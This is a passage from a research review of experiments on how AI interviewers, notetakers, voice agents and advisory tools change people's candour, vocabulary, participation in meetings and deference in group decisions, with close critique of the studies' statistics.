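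Some experiments that observed behaviour also found that people disclosed more to a person, or to a chatbot presented as one. Guy Laban, who studies how people talk to robots, had 22 adults talk to two chatbots that used the same language. They disclosed more to the one introduced as a human, according to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, by Laban's group, cites an earlier finding that people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot. Kleinert's 2026 paper is titled *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions, but only when labelled as human*.

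Lucas and Laban both varied whether people thought a human was involved, and got opposite results. Perhaps this is because the human's role differed. A hidden operator in Lucas's medical screening could judge participants and offer little in return, while a human in Laban's personal conversations could offer understanding. If that is right, people will treat a manager who reads transcripts more like Lucas's operator. But Laban's experiment was very small, and nobody has tested this explanation directly in either setting.

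### Typing and speaking

Much of the evidence on chatbots comes from typed conversations, but meetings are spoken. In the randomised study *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), participants who typed disclosed more about themselves than those who spoke. The researchers suggest that typing is more private, especially in public places, where others can overhear speech.

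Privacy may not be the whole explanation. In text chats, the chatbot disclosed about as much about itself as the participants did, and people tend to disclose more to a chatbot that shares information about itself. An engaging voice also drew more disclosure than a neutral one. Results from typed interviews probably overstate how frank people will be out loud, and in a meeting other people can always hear what they say.

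### Promising to forget

If people are wary of a lasting record, an AI that promises to forget might get franker answers. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested this with 127 Americans who chatted with a bot on two days. The bot introduced itself to half of them as a friendly stranger that wouldn't remember the conversation, and to the rest as a companion that would remember and get to know them. It asked about loneliness and lost relationships on one day and hobbies on the other.

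When the questions about loneliness came first, people were more comfortable with the forgetful stranger than with the companion (about 5.9 against 5.2 on a 7-point scale). When the questions about hobbies came first, that difference disappeared, and people enjoyed the companion more. People wrote somewhat more to the stranger (84 words against 71), but that difference could easily be chance.

The promise made no significant difference to how honest people said they had been. They rated their honesty 6.58 out of 7 with the stranger and 6.45 with the companion, which left almost no room for improvement. These ratings may also be too high, since one person who talked to the companion admitted, "I kept some responses vague".

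The stranger and the companion also differed in character, not only in memory. The promise wasn't strictly true either, because the researchers logged every message for debugging and to count words, although they didn't read the contents.

In *Tailored to you* (2026), a longer-term study of personalised chatbots, people shared more opinions and personal experiences with a chatbot that had a memory than with the control version. Memory may help people who talk to the same system for weeks, though forgetting may help someone who has one awkward thing to say to a stranger. A team that meets every Monday is closer to the long-term users, but people outside the team can also look at the notetaker's memory.

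### Who reads the answers

*Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a short review of research on conversational software, says people confide in machines mainly because they feel less judged and because some believe machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. Both reasons should weaken once people expect a human to read the record. A patient who tells a chatbot about his drinking because it can't think less of him may say less if he expects his doctor to read the conversation.

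People often don't know that a human may read their chatbot conversations. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, examined the terms of the main chatbots and found that every provider reserves the right for humans to read conversations. Only Google's Gemini warned users of this in the interface. Some chats that humans have reviewed can be kept for up to three years after the user deletes them. People may therefore be frank with chatbots partly because they wrongly assume no human can read the conversation, and a clear warning could make them less frank.

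Lucas's earlier experiments varied whether people thought a human was involved during the conversation. A later study comes closer to varying who reads the record afterwards. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) studied US service members, who may worry that admitting to post-traumatic stress will damage their careers. According to Open Minds' *Virtual Interviewer Helps Veterans Disclose Post Traumatic Stress Disorder*, the first of its two experiments compared the official health assessments of 29 people on active duty with an anonymised version. Participants reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than on either form. Comparing the two forms shows how anonymity affects written answers, while comparing the interviewer with the anonymised form shows that conversation itself may help. Neither comparison shows whether people would still have confided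 in the interviewer if their commander could read the transcript.

None of these experiments kept the AI interview the same while varying who would read it later. Jabarian and Henkel's experiment closely resembled most workplaces in that every applicant knew a recruiter would review the recording, but this was true of both the AI and the human interviews.

The missing experiment would have an AI interview employees about their mistakes at work, after telling each one that the transcript would go to nobody, to an outside researcher, or to their manager. The questions would cover mistakes that company records could confirm, such as missed deadlines, so that the researchers could count true admissions rather than how much people said. If people tell an AI more because nobody is judging them, they should admit the most when nobody will read the transcript and the least when their manager will.

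### Alone with an AI, or in company

An AI interviewer replaces a person, while an AI notetaker usually joins people who are already there. The table lists who is listening in each case.

| Situation | Who hears the words at once | Who may read them later |
|---|---|---|
| Human interviewer | The interviewer | Anyone who sees the notes |
| AI interviewer, answers kept from the employer | No person | Researchers or the provider |
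| AI interviewer in the recruitment trial | No person | The recruiter who decides |
| Meeting with no record | Colleagues | Nobody |
| Meeting with an AI notetaker | Colleagues | Anyone with access to the transcript |

The gain in candour that Lucas measured came from removing a human listener. An AI notetaker in a meeting leaves all the colleagues in place and adds people who can read the record later. An engineer who would admit a design error to a chatbot still has to admit it in front of her team, and the admission is now searchable. The notetaker removes a listener only when it replaces a human minute-taker, who was seldom the person whose opinion people feared.

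*The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026) studies an intermediate case, in which an AI assisted human interviewers in real time. The interviewee was playing a role and had been told not to give exhaustive answers unless the interviewer probed, so the study can't show whether the AI made her more or less candid.

A committee could try to hear more candid objections by having each member talk to an AI alone before the meeting and letting the AI pass them on without names. But in a committee of five, the others could often guess who had raised an objection, and members who expected that would have a reason to be as careful with the AI as with one another.

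## Experiments on how an AI changes a group's talk

An AI interviewer listens to one person at a time, but people in a meeting mostly talk to each other. An AI can influence that talk by introducing words and topics that people then use among themselves. Researchers can measure this effect more directly than they can measure candour, because they know which words the AI used. An AI can also change who speaks, for example by asking quiet people whether they have felt able to contribute.

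### A warm chatbot and a formal one

Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, ran two experiments on spillover. In the first, 97 people on a US university campus used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints, such as one about films that keep buffering. The researchers randomly gave each person a chatbot instructed to be either warm and sympathetic or formal and neutral. The word "sorry" appeared for 35 people with the warm chatbot and 3 with the formal one, while "regarding" appeared for 3 with the warm chatbot and 32 with the formal one. Both chatbots often used "please" and "response".

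Each person then talked face to face with an interviewer for about five minutes on how a customer service team should handle complaints. The interviewer didn't know which chatbot the person had used and didn't ask about AI.

Anyone discussing complaints will share many words with a chatbot that has just discussed complaints, even if the chatbot had no influence. Riedl and colleagues allowed for this with a permutation test:

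1. For each remark in an interview, count the words that also appeared in that person's own chatbot session.
2. Swap in the session of a random person who used the other chatbot, and count again.
3. Repeat the swap 2,000 times to see how much overlap to expect if the chatbot's style made no difference.
4. Check how often the swapped sessions overlap with the interviews as much as the real ones do.

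Suppose someone with the warm chatbot says, "I'd say sorry and let them know about the issue." Their own session might contain "sorry", "let", "know" and "issue", an overlap of four words. A session with the formal chatbot might contain all of these except "sorry", an overlap of three. Only "sorry" is a sign of the chatbot's style, since the other three words come from the topic.

In the real interviews, the average overlap was 3.00 words per remark with people's own sessions and 2.79 with the swapped ones. The swapped sessions had as much overlap as the real ones in fewer than 2 percent of the repetitions (P = 0.0185). The result held when the researchers left out remarks that mentioned the AI.

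### Less than one extra word

The difference is 0.21 words per remark, or about one extra word in every five remarks. Riedl and colleagues describe a larger effect. Using a regression that allows for the length of each remark and for each person's habits, they estimate that people used 16 percent more of the words they had seen. They equate this with roughly one additional word in a typical remark of 20 words, but 16 percent of the average of 2.79 shared words is only 0.45. A 16 percent increase adds a whole word only if a remark already shares about six words with the chatbot's text, more than twice the average. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 36 percent.

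Some of the 0.21 may not come from the chatbot. Participants wrote roughly one further prompt per complaint, and ChatGPT tends to reuse the words in a prompt. Someone who asks it to offer a refund gets a reply containing "refund", and may well mention refunds in the interview because refunds were their own idea. The swapped session belongs to a different person, so it is less likely to contain the word. The test therefore compares two people as well as two styles. A cleaner test would leave out each person's own session and compare their remarks with the sessions of other people who had the same chatbot, and then with those of people who had the other one.

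The interview also covered the task people had just finished. A participant who says the team should apologise first may be recommending an approach she has come to prefer, not unconsciously repeating a word. That would still be influence, perhaps a more important kind, but it wouldn't fit the researchers' view that the influence is mostly automatic.

A written test that Riedl and colleagues had mentioned in their pre-study plan found no effect. Participants wrote how a team should handle complaints, before and after using the chatbot. The later answers of people who had used the same chatbot were no more alike than chance would produce (P = 0.442). Riedl and colleagues note that the answers were short and varied a lot from person to person, so the test could easily have missed an effect. They then tried 40 versions of another analysis on the same answers. One method that corrected for the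 number of attempts gave P = 0.142, and one that did not gave a tiny P-value. The interviews remain the main evidence, and they show a small effect a few minutes after people used the chatbot.

### Diamonds become gems

In the second experiment, the AI joined the conversation. Working over video calls, 69 people in 20 teams of three or four had 40 minutes to solve a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. They had to work out hidden rules, such as that the "octopus curse" affects a chest if its gems aren't touching. Every five to seven minutes, a voice called the AI Puzzle Master gave them a clue. The clues were either helpful or unhelpful, and some of the unhelpful ones were false. The voice was either a professional actress or a robotic text-to-speech program. Five teams heard each combination of clue type and voice.

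Many of the symbols have no standard names, so teams had to agree on names themselves. One team called the gems "diamonds" seven times in the first 15 minutes. Then a clue mentioned "gems", and the team said "gem" the next eight times. Another team trusted its assistant but kept saying "heartbreak" or "heart" for what the clue had called the "quadruple bypass".

Riedl and colleagues measured how often teams, when mentioning something, used the assistant's word for it. They used difference-in-differences, as in the Federal Reserve study, but compared words instead of committee members. If a clue mentioned the pirate curse, they compared the change in how teams referred to that curse with the change for curses the clue hadn't mentioned. This controls for any general drift towards shared vocabulary as a team gets to know the puzzle.

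After a clue, teams' use of the assistant's word for a curse rose by an average of 6 percentage points (P < 0.01). The table shows the change for each combination, calculated by adding coefficients from the researchers' regression.

| Change in use of the assistant's words (percentage points) | Helpful clues | Unhelpful clues |
|---|---|---|
| Human voice | +15 | +11 |
| Robotic voice | +6 | −1 |

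Riedl and colleagues write that the assistant's words for the curses did not affect teams with unhelpful clues. In the table, this is true only of the robotic voice. Each cell has five teams, so one or two unusual teams could account for much of the difference between cells.

The researchers report strong spillover of minor terms from unhelpful assistants. They argue that teams can consciously resist a bad assistant's main terms but still absorb the rest. This result depends on one word, "gems", because the assistant never said "symbols", the only other minor term they tracked. The reported effect of 27 percentage points combines a rise of about 11 points in the use of "gems" in teams with unhelpful clues and a fall of 16 points in teams with helpful ones. It's hard to see why a helpful assistant would put people off saying "gems", so some of the effect is probably noise.

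### Topics, shared understanding and pronouns

Teams talked more about whichever curse the assistant had just mentioned than they did at other times (P < 0.001). This happened even when the assistant's clues were poor. The team that had been saying "diamonds" received an unhelpful clue about the "computer hex", which it had not yet discussed, and switched to that subject. A later clue contradicted a pattern the team had begun to see. One member suspected that the clues were meant to mislead, and another answered, "We have to trust the Puzzle Master." The team didn't finish the puzzle. An agent that posts unrequested answers in a meeting, like the Facilitator feature Microsoft plans, could redirect a discussion in the same way, even with a wrong answer.

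The effect on a team's shared mental model, or common picture of its task, is much less certain. After the puzzle, participants rated six statements, such as whether their team knew specific strategies for its tasks. The researchers measured agreement by how little the ratings differed within a team. Agreement was poor in teams with an unhelpful human voice and good in teams with an unhelpful robotic one. Riedl and colleagues report the difference among the four conditions as F(3,65) = 5.5, P = 0.041.

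Those numbers can't both be right. F is the ratio of the variation between conditions to the variation within them, and an F of 5.5 with these degrees of freedom gives a P of about 0.002. For a P of 0.041, F would have to be about 2.9. The 65 is a further problem, because it implies 69 data points, one for each person. Agreement is a property of a team, and there were only 20 teams. If the researchers gave each member the team's score, the same data analysed by team would give roughly:

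F = 5.5 × 16 / 65 ≈ 1.4

That is far from statistically significant (P ≈ 0.3). The published figures don't show which calculation the researchers used, so this result needs a correction or a reanalysis before anyone relies on it.

The researchers also counted pronouns, because earlier studies link frequent use of words such as "we" to cohesion. "We" was the most common pronoun in teams with a helpful human voice and rare in teams with an unhelpful one. Teams with the unhelpful robot seemed the most cohesive, and Riedl and colleagues suggest that these teams united against an outsider. In their survey, 93 percent of people in those teams didn't regard the assistant as part of the team, which fits that idea. But the pronoun counts are raw totals for each condition, with no statistical test, and one talkative team could produce the pattern.

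### No team without an AI

Every team in the puzzle experiment had an assistant, so the researchers can't tell whether teams with an AI talk differently from teams without one. They can only compare one kind of assistant with another, or the minutes after a clue with other minutes. They write that the unhelpful human voice disrupted the "natural alignment" of teams' understanding, but they had no teams without an assistant to compare against.

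The assistant also wasn't an AI listener, because it was a set of recordings that the researchers played at fixed times and it heard nothing. A tape of a human games master might have had the same effect. Riedl and colleagues expect that even a printed instruction sheet would produce similar spillover, but they argue that an AI's language matters more than a sheet's because it's harder to check in advance.

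Using the assistant's words didn't necessarily help or harm the teams. Westby, Radke and colleagues (2024), in *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, describe an experiment with the same design and apparently the same 20 teams. The type of voice made no significant difference to performance, trust or how intelligent the assistant seemed, although the human voice seemed to spread the assistant's vocabulary best. Only the quality of the clues predicted how far teams had got after 30 minutes.

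*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that did include groups without an AI. In it, 905 people chatted by text for ten minutes in groups of three, some of which had one or two AI members instructed to be either supportive or contrarian. Nobody told the participants that a teammate might be an AI, and they were poor at detecting it. Contrarian AI members lowered the quality of the discussion and people's psychological safety, their sense that they could speak up without suffering for it. Supportive ones improved the discussion and left psychological safety unchanged.

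These participants didn't know about the AI, so they can't have been holding back from it or performing for it, and the effect came from what it wrote. In most offices an announcement or an icon tells people that the AI is there, which could strengthen or weaken that effect. The experiment also used typed chat among strangers, and a silent notetaker, unlike the AI in the experiment, contributes no arguments to react to.

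An AI notetaker supplies words when it sends out its summary. The first experiment by Riedl and colleagues is the closest to that situation, because people read the AI's text alone and later discussed the same subject with someone else. A company could test the effect directly and cheaply by having the software write "understaffing" in the summaries for half its teams and "resource gap" in the rest, then counting both phrases in the next week's meetings. For each phrase, the teams that hadn't read it in their summaries would show how often people use it anyway.

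### A teammate with a woman's voice

An AI's voice may also affect who contributes. In *The Sound of Support*, Hwang and Won (2024) tested this at Cornell University with 178 people in 60 online teams, each with either two women and one man or two men and one woman. A voice agent joined each team and contributed an idea or an argument after every three turns by participants. All the participants believed the agent was an AI, but a researcher was playing recorded lines written by ChatGPT. Each team did one task with a female-sounding agent and another with a male-sounding agent. One task was to think of ways to save water or energy, and the other was to decide which employees to promote.

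Women who were the only woman in their team talked less than women in mostly female teams, but they came up with more ideas when the agent sounded female, more even than the women in mostly female teams. The agent's voice made little difference to how much they talked, although according to the paper's abstract they also talked more with the female agent. The abstract and the results also conflict about lone men. According to the abstract, these men became more talkative with a male-sounding agent, but according to the results they were especially talkative with a female-sounding one.

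The finding about ideas is less solid than it looks. Each team did the idea task only once, so the study compares roughly 15 lone women who heard a female voice with 15 others who heard a male voice. The statistical test also includes women in the majority and men, so a significant result doesn't show that those two small groups differ. Women who reported more severe marginalisation in the past showed no significant benefit, though they might need support most.

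No team worked without an agent, so the experiment can't show whether a female-sounding agent helps a lone woman or a male-sounding one holds her back. The agent also left the people less time to speak. The three of them each spoke for an average of 27 percent of the time, which implies that the agent spoke for about a fifth of it, or two minutes in a ten-minute discussion.

### An agent that asks the quiet people

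An agent can also try to change who speaks by putting questions and requests to participants. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a "virtual co-host" for video meetings and tested it with 68 people, mostly recruited through universities, in seven groups with the co-host and five without it. The groups imagined that they were adrift in a lifeboat and ranked 15 items by their importance for survival. The co-host announced that it would be "observing conversational dynamics", a deliberately vague description, but it recorded only how long each person spoke. It then privately asked people who had said little whether they felt able to express themselves and whether others were inhibiting them. If someone reported a problem, the co-host sent the meeting's host advice and a chart of speaking times. It could also ask the most talkative person to make room for others.

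The participants whom Houtti and colleagues interviewed reported no discomfort at being observed. One said they would probably be more honest with the co-host because it was "an inanimate being". That is one person's expectation, and people who feel comfortable being observed may still change what they say. The researchers also recorded every meeting, so the groups without the co-host were observed too.

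People confided in the co-host only briefly. Of the 17 people it questioned, 14 answered the first question, 11 answered two, and 7 answered all three. The last question invited them to send the host an anonymous comment, and only one person sent one.

The co-host's advice changed little. Two of the three people it asked to talk less never noticed its messages. The third thought they were already being fair, while the rapid pace frustrated a quieter member of the same meeting. One host did 69 percent of the talking and finished the meeting in about 13 minutes, less than half the usual time. That host ignored the text but looked at the charts, and said that anyone with something to say would have said it.

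Groups with the co-host still rated their meetings better in some ways. They averaged 6.18 on a scale of communication problems, where lower is better, against 8.45 in the other groups (P = 0.005). They also reported less interference from status differences, though not better discussion or teamwork. The co-host rarely found a problem to act on, so in two groups the researchers triggered its advice by hand. The improvement in ratings was much the same without those interventions. Houtti and colleagues conclude that this was an AI placebo effect, in which people rate an experience more highly because they expect AI to improve it. Their test treats the 68 people as independent, although members of the same group rated the same meeting, so it probably overstates how certain the difference is.

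An organisation that surveys its staff after buying a meeting assistant could get the same misleading result, because staff may say that meetings have improved even though the same people still do most of the talking. Measuring speaking time, as studies of recorded company meetings do, would show whether that had changed.

### Emily in the lab and at a consulting firm

Several of the same researchers built Emily, the agent in *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, to have more influence than the co-host. Emily collects comments after a meeting and passes them on anonymously before the next one. It then asks each person to set a goal and recall a time they fell short of it. Psychologists call this the induced hypocrisy procedure and expect people to change their behaviour once they notice that it doesn't match their values.

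The study's abstract says that Emily made speaking times more balanced, but the change could easily be due to chance. Every group also held its ordinary meeting before the one with Emily's coaching. Members may have been more relaxed or more practised the second time, which could explain both the more even talk and the better ratings they gave on four of five measures of meeting quality. The researchers did allow for a placebo effect by having Emily send a message before the first meeting too.

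A trial with ten people at a small consulting firm gave weaker results. Their ratings of the meetings didn't significantly improve. In the lab, 20 of 28 people had given Emily a comment to pass on, but at the firm only 4 of 10 did, and three of those four offered only praise. Employees said they were rushing between calls and questions about inclusion didn't suit a quick check-in about the day's work. Most of the meetings also had only two people, so leaving off a name would hardly have hidden who sent a comment.

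Junior staff saw more value in Emily than senior staff did. One senior person objected that employees who let an AI deliver their criticism would never learn to do it themselves. But Emily unexpectedly helped the same person reflect. When Emily rejected a hurried answer, they stopped to think and realised that for months they had been expecting too much of a colleague.

### ChatGPT's words in podcasts

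Spillover could also reach conversations where no AI is involved. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for it in podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). A 2026 revision covers 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours of talk. The researchers used software to exclude scripted episodes, because a podcaster reading ChatGPT's text aloud hasn't adopted its vocabulary.

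Researchers first had GPT models polish texts that people had written and noted which words became more common. "Delve", "showcase" and "intricacies" were near the top. They then used a method called synthetic control, which matched each word with a mix of other words that ChatGPT doesn't overuse and whose combined use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The gap between the word and its mix after the release is their estimate of ChatGPT's effect. With invented numbers, if the mix predicts "delve" in 100 of every 10,000 episodes and it occurs in 144, the effect is 44 percent.

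The table shows the gap for "delve" in the first half of the second year after the release and in the latest six months of data, which end in April 2026.

| Type of podcast | Months 13 to 18 after release | Latest six months |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The rise was clearest in science and technology podcasts, where the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 22 to 63 percent. In sports podcasts, use fell slightly. Use of the word fell everywhere in the table after mid-2024, when people had begun to recognise it as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed popular. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts relative to their comparison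 mix, 13 of them clearly.

To check whether the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, Yakura and colleagues repeated their analysis with 28 earlier, false release dates and found no rise at any of them. Their comparison has other weaknesses. ChatGPT may also have changed how people use the words in the comparison mix, and speakers may have picked up "delve" from articles or other people without ever using a chatbot. The researchers also count every episode in which a word occurs, so an episode whose host mocks ChatGPT for saying "delve" counts as a use of the word. That could inflate the rise for "delve", but it's a less likely explanation for "boast".

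In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024), Geng, Chen and colleagues studied more than 30,000 machine-learning papers and 1,000 conference presentations and found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more frequent in both. Yakura and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube. Speakers often write out such talks or follow notes, so some may have been reading a chatbot's words. The podcasts are better evidence of spillover into speech, though their hosts and guests are not typical speakers.

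### A mug or a cup

Yakura and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot alone could cause such a change. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". Participants also described the pictures aloud. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

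This effect is much larger than the one in the customer service interviews, which was a fifth of a word per remark. The game required people to name objects, and the chatbot had just supplied a name for each kind. Riedl and colleagues warn that such naming tasks may exaggerate spillover, because people in ordinary conversation can describe a thing in many ways or not mention it at all. A meeting where everyone has to refer to the same project and uses the name in the AI's summary may be closer to the game, while an open discussion of what has gone wrong with that project is probably closer to the interviews.

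## Experiments on groups that decide with AI advice

The AI Puzzle Master gave teams clues, but some AI listeners recommend an answer to the question a group is deciding. In an early experiment, groups followed such advice more often than individuals did, whether or not it was right.

### Predicting who will reoffend

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang, Lu and colleagues asked 326 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw each defendant's age, record and current charge, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US states have used. COMPAS was right about only 56.7 percent of the defendants in the pool. Some participants decided alone, while others discussed each case by text chat in groups of two or three until they agreed.

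| Percentage of cases | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with COMPAS when it was right | 63 | 76 |
| Agreed with COMPAS when it was wrong | 53 | 68 |
| Made the correct prediction | 55.3 | 57.8 |

Groups' accuracy rose 13 percentage points on the cases COMPAS got right and fell 15 on those it got wrong. Because COMPAS was right only slightly more than half the time, the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out, and the difference in overall accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

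COMPAS's prediction was the first message in every chat, and some groups began by agreeing or disagreeing with it. Others used it to end an argument. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." COMPAS was barely better than chance on these cases, so it was not a reliable way to break a tie.

Deciding in a group also had advantages. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about White ones, while for groups the gap was 1.8 points. Groups were more confident than individuals when they correctly rejected the AI's advice.

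Every group saw COMPAS's advice, so the experiment can't show how many of the groups' mistakes the advice caused. People and software can misjudge the same defendant for the same reason, such as a long criminal record, and group discussion may strengthen an error that most members already shared. Some of the extra agreement with COMPAS might have appeared even if nobody had seen its predictions.

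Professional teams with a better tool may also do better than strangers online. *Better Together?* (2025) is a field experiment in which child-protection teams made decisions with an algorithm's help. It reports that the tool was a success and suggests that working in teams may have contributed, although the researchers couldn't compare teams with individuals directly.

### An AI that argues back

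One remedy for a group that agrees too easily is a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view. People in this role often argue unconvincingly because they don't believe what they are saying, and they may worry about annoying their colleagues. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to a language model in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*.

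In another experiment on predicting reoffending, 350 people worked in 120 groups. Each person made a private prediction, saw the prediction of an AI called RiskComp, and then discussed the case with the group. The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with relatively few earlier offences. In the cases the groups discussed, it was right about only 37.5 percent of such defendants, compared with 62.5 percent of the others. For the defendants left out of the training data, a group would have done better by always predicting the opposite of what RiskComp predicted than by following it.

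The devil's advocate challenged either RiskComp or the group's initial majority, and either posted three criticisms at the start or replied to members throughout the discussion. Only the version that challenged RiskComp throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate, by 0.135 on a standardised scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269, P = 0.047). The researchers tested all four versions on several outcomes, so one result this close to the significance threshold could easily be chance. The devil's advocate was mainly meant to reduce agreement with wrong advice, but no version did so significantly.

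Groups with the most successful version of the devil's advocate enjoyed the process least and felt least successful, although they were the most accurate. They wrote more, but rated their teammates' information as less useful than groups without a devil's advocate did (3.82 against 4.41 out of 5). When the AI repeated itself, some participants decided to ignore it.

An AI that disagrees may help people who are afraid to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said an AI devil's advocate made them feel less alone, because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought the group might as well save its energy and do without the AI if the decision would be the same either way. Yan and colleagues found that undisclosed contrarian AIs made people feel less safe speaking up, but a group that has knowingly chosen a devil's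 advocate may take its objections less personally.

### When following the AI is the right choice

Whether following an AI counts as deference depends on how accurate it is compared with the group. Suppose that an AI is right about 80 percent of yes-or-no questions and each committee member is right about 70 percent. If everyone defers to the AI, the committee is right 80 percent of the time. That is slightly better than an independent majority of three members, which is right 78.4 percent of the time. A majority of five is right when all five, exactly four or exactly three members are right:

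0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837

If the only options are to obey the AI or ignore it, a committee of three should obey it and a committee of five should ignore it.

Both committees can do better by combining the AI's view with their own. If all errors are independent, each view should count in proportion to the logarithm of its odds of being right. The AI's odds are 4 to 1 and a member's are 7 to 3, so the AI should count for about 1.6 members. A committee of five should therefore follow the AI unless at least four members disagree with it. The committee is then right if the AI is right and at least two members agree with it, or if the AI is wrong and at least four members are right:

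0.8 × 0.969 + 0.2 × 0.528 = 0.881

The committee is now right 88.1 percent of the time, more often than either the AI or the members alone. When three of the five members disagree with the AI, the AI still has a 63 percent chance of being right, so following it is warranted reliance. When four disagree, that chance falls to 24 percent, and following it is deference. An observer who knew only that the committee had followed an AI against most of its members couldn't tell which had happened.

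All these figures assume that members make their mistakes independently of one another and of the AI. Real colleagues often read the same briefing and trained in the same profession. Suppose that on some share of questions, c, all five members think exactly alike, so that together they are only as accurate as one person. Their majority is then right with this probability:

(1 − c) × 0.837 + c × 0.70

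When c reaches about 27 percent, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, and five people are no longer more accurate than the AI. Errors that members share with the AI also do harm. If everyone asked the same chatbot about the question before the meeting, their agreement with it adds little evidence that it is right.

### Hearing the AI first or last

An AI that speaks before the members have made up their minds can create shared errors of this kind. Natali (2026) distinguishes between groups that deliberate first and groups that begin with the AI's view. The example above shows why the order could matter. Suppose the AI speaks first, and each of the five members independently adopts its answer on half the questions and uses their own judgement on the rest. Each member's accuracy rises from 70 to 75 percent, but the accuracy of their majority falls from 83.7 to 82.6 percent.

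Hearing the AI last preserves the members' independent views, and it also allows a researcher to measure deference. To separate deference from warranted reliance, a study needs to record:

1. each member's private answer before the AI gives its view
2. the AI's answer and the group's final answer
3. the correct answer, including for many questions on which the AI was wrong
4. how accurate the group is without the AI, and the AI without the group.

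The first three show how often people abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, or a wrong answer for its correct one. The fourth shows whether people and the AI do better together than either does alone. In the first experiment by Chiang and colleagues, groups saw COMPAS's prediction from the start, so the researchers could measure how often groups agreed with it but not how often it changed someone's mind.

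*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) analysed a randomised trial of a risk assessment that advised a judge on whether to impose cash bail. The advice didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made them worse.

### Several AIs that agree

A committee may soon hear from more than one AI, for instance if several members bring their own assistants. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people, each working alone, advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70 percent of the time. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. They answered each question before and after seeing the advice.

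Compared with one AI, three AIs made people more accurate about incomes (73.7 percent against 70.6) and dating, but not about reoffending. Five AIs did not improve accuracy further. Whether the AIs agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table shows what people did when they had initially disagreed with the majority of three AIs.

| Percentage of cases | All three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
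|---|---|---|
| **Switched from a wrong answer to the AIs' right one** | | |
| Income | 90 | 46 |
| Reoffending | 54 | 31 |
| Dating | 59 | 37 |
| **Kept a right answer when the AIs were wrong** | | |
| Income | 21 | 60 |
| Reoffending | 42 | 75 |
| Dating | 32 | 65 |

When the AIs were unanimous, people were much more willing to correct their own mistakes and much less willing to stand by a correct answer. This is partly reasonable, because three independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time are right 93 percent of the time when they all agree. But these AIs all learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped, and their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

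In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed factual claims and matters of opinion with three AI agents in a group chat. On factual claims, people changed their views fastest when all three agents opposed them, and least when two agents agreed with them and one disagreed. Lee and Lee suggest that a lone dissenter reduces the pressure to conform, but here most of the agents already agreed with the participant, so there was little pressure to reduce.

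In another condition, the two supportive agents changed sides one after the other. On factual claims, people ended up more confident than those whose supportive agents never switched, perhaps because a gradual shift looks like growing evidence. But some people suspected the agents were coordinating and became more attached to their original view.

Whether people conform to machines seems to depend on the setting. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites one experiment that found no significant conformity to a group of robots and another in which people did conform. Children have also conformed to robots in a test where adults tended not to.

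### Facts that only one member knows

An AI can also help a group without recommending an answer, by drawing out what the members know. Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to study how groups share information. In these tasks, each member has some facts that nobody else has, and the group can find the best option only by combining them. But groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five discussed by text chat which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. Eldoron was the best choice if the group combined all the facts, but each member's own facts favoured Myloria. Some groups had an AI facilitator, which posted every 90 seconds and was given none of the facts. Others had a human volunteer as facilitator, one written reminder to share information, or no help.

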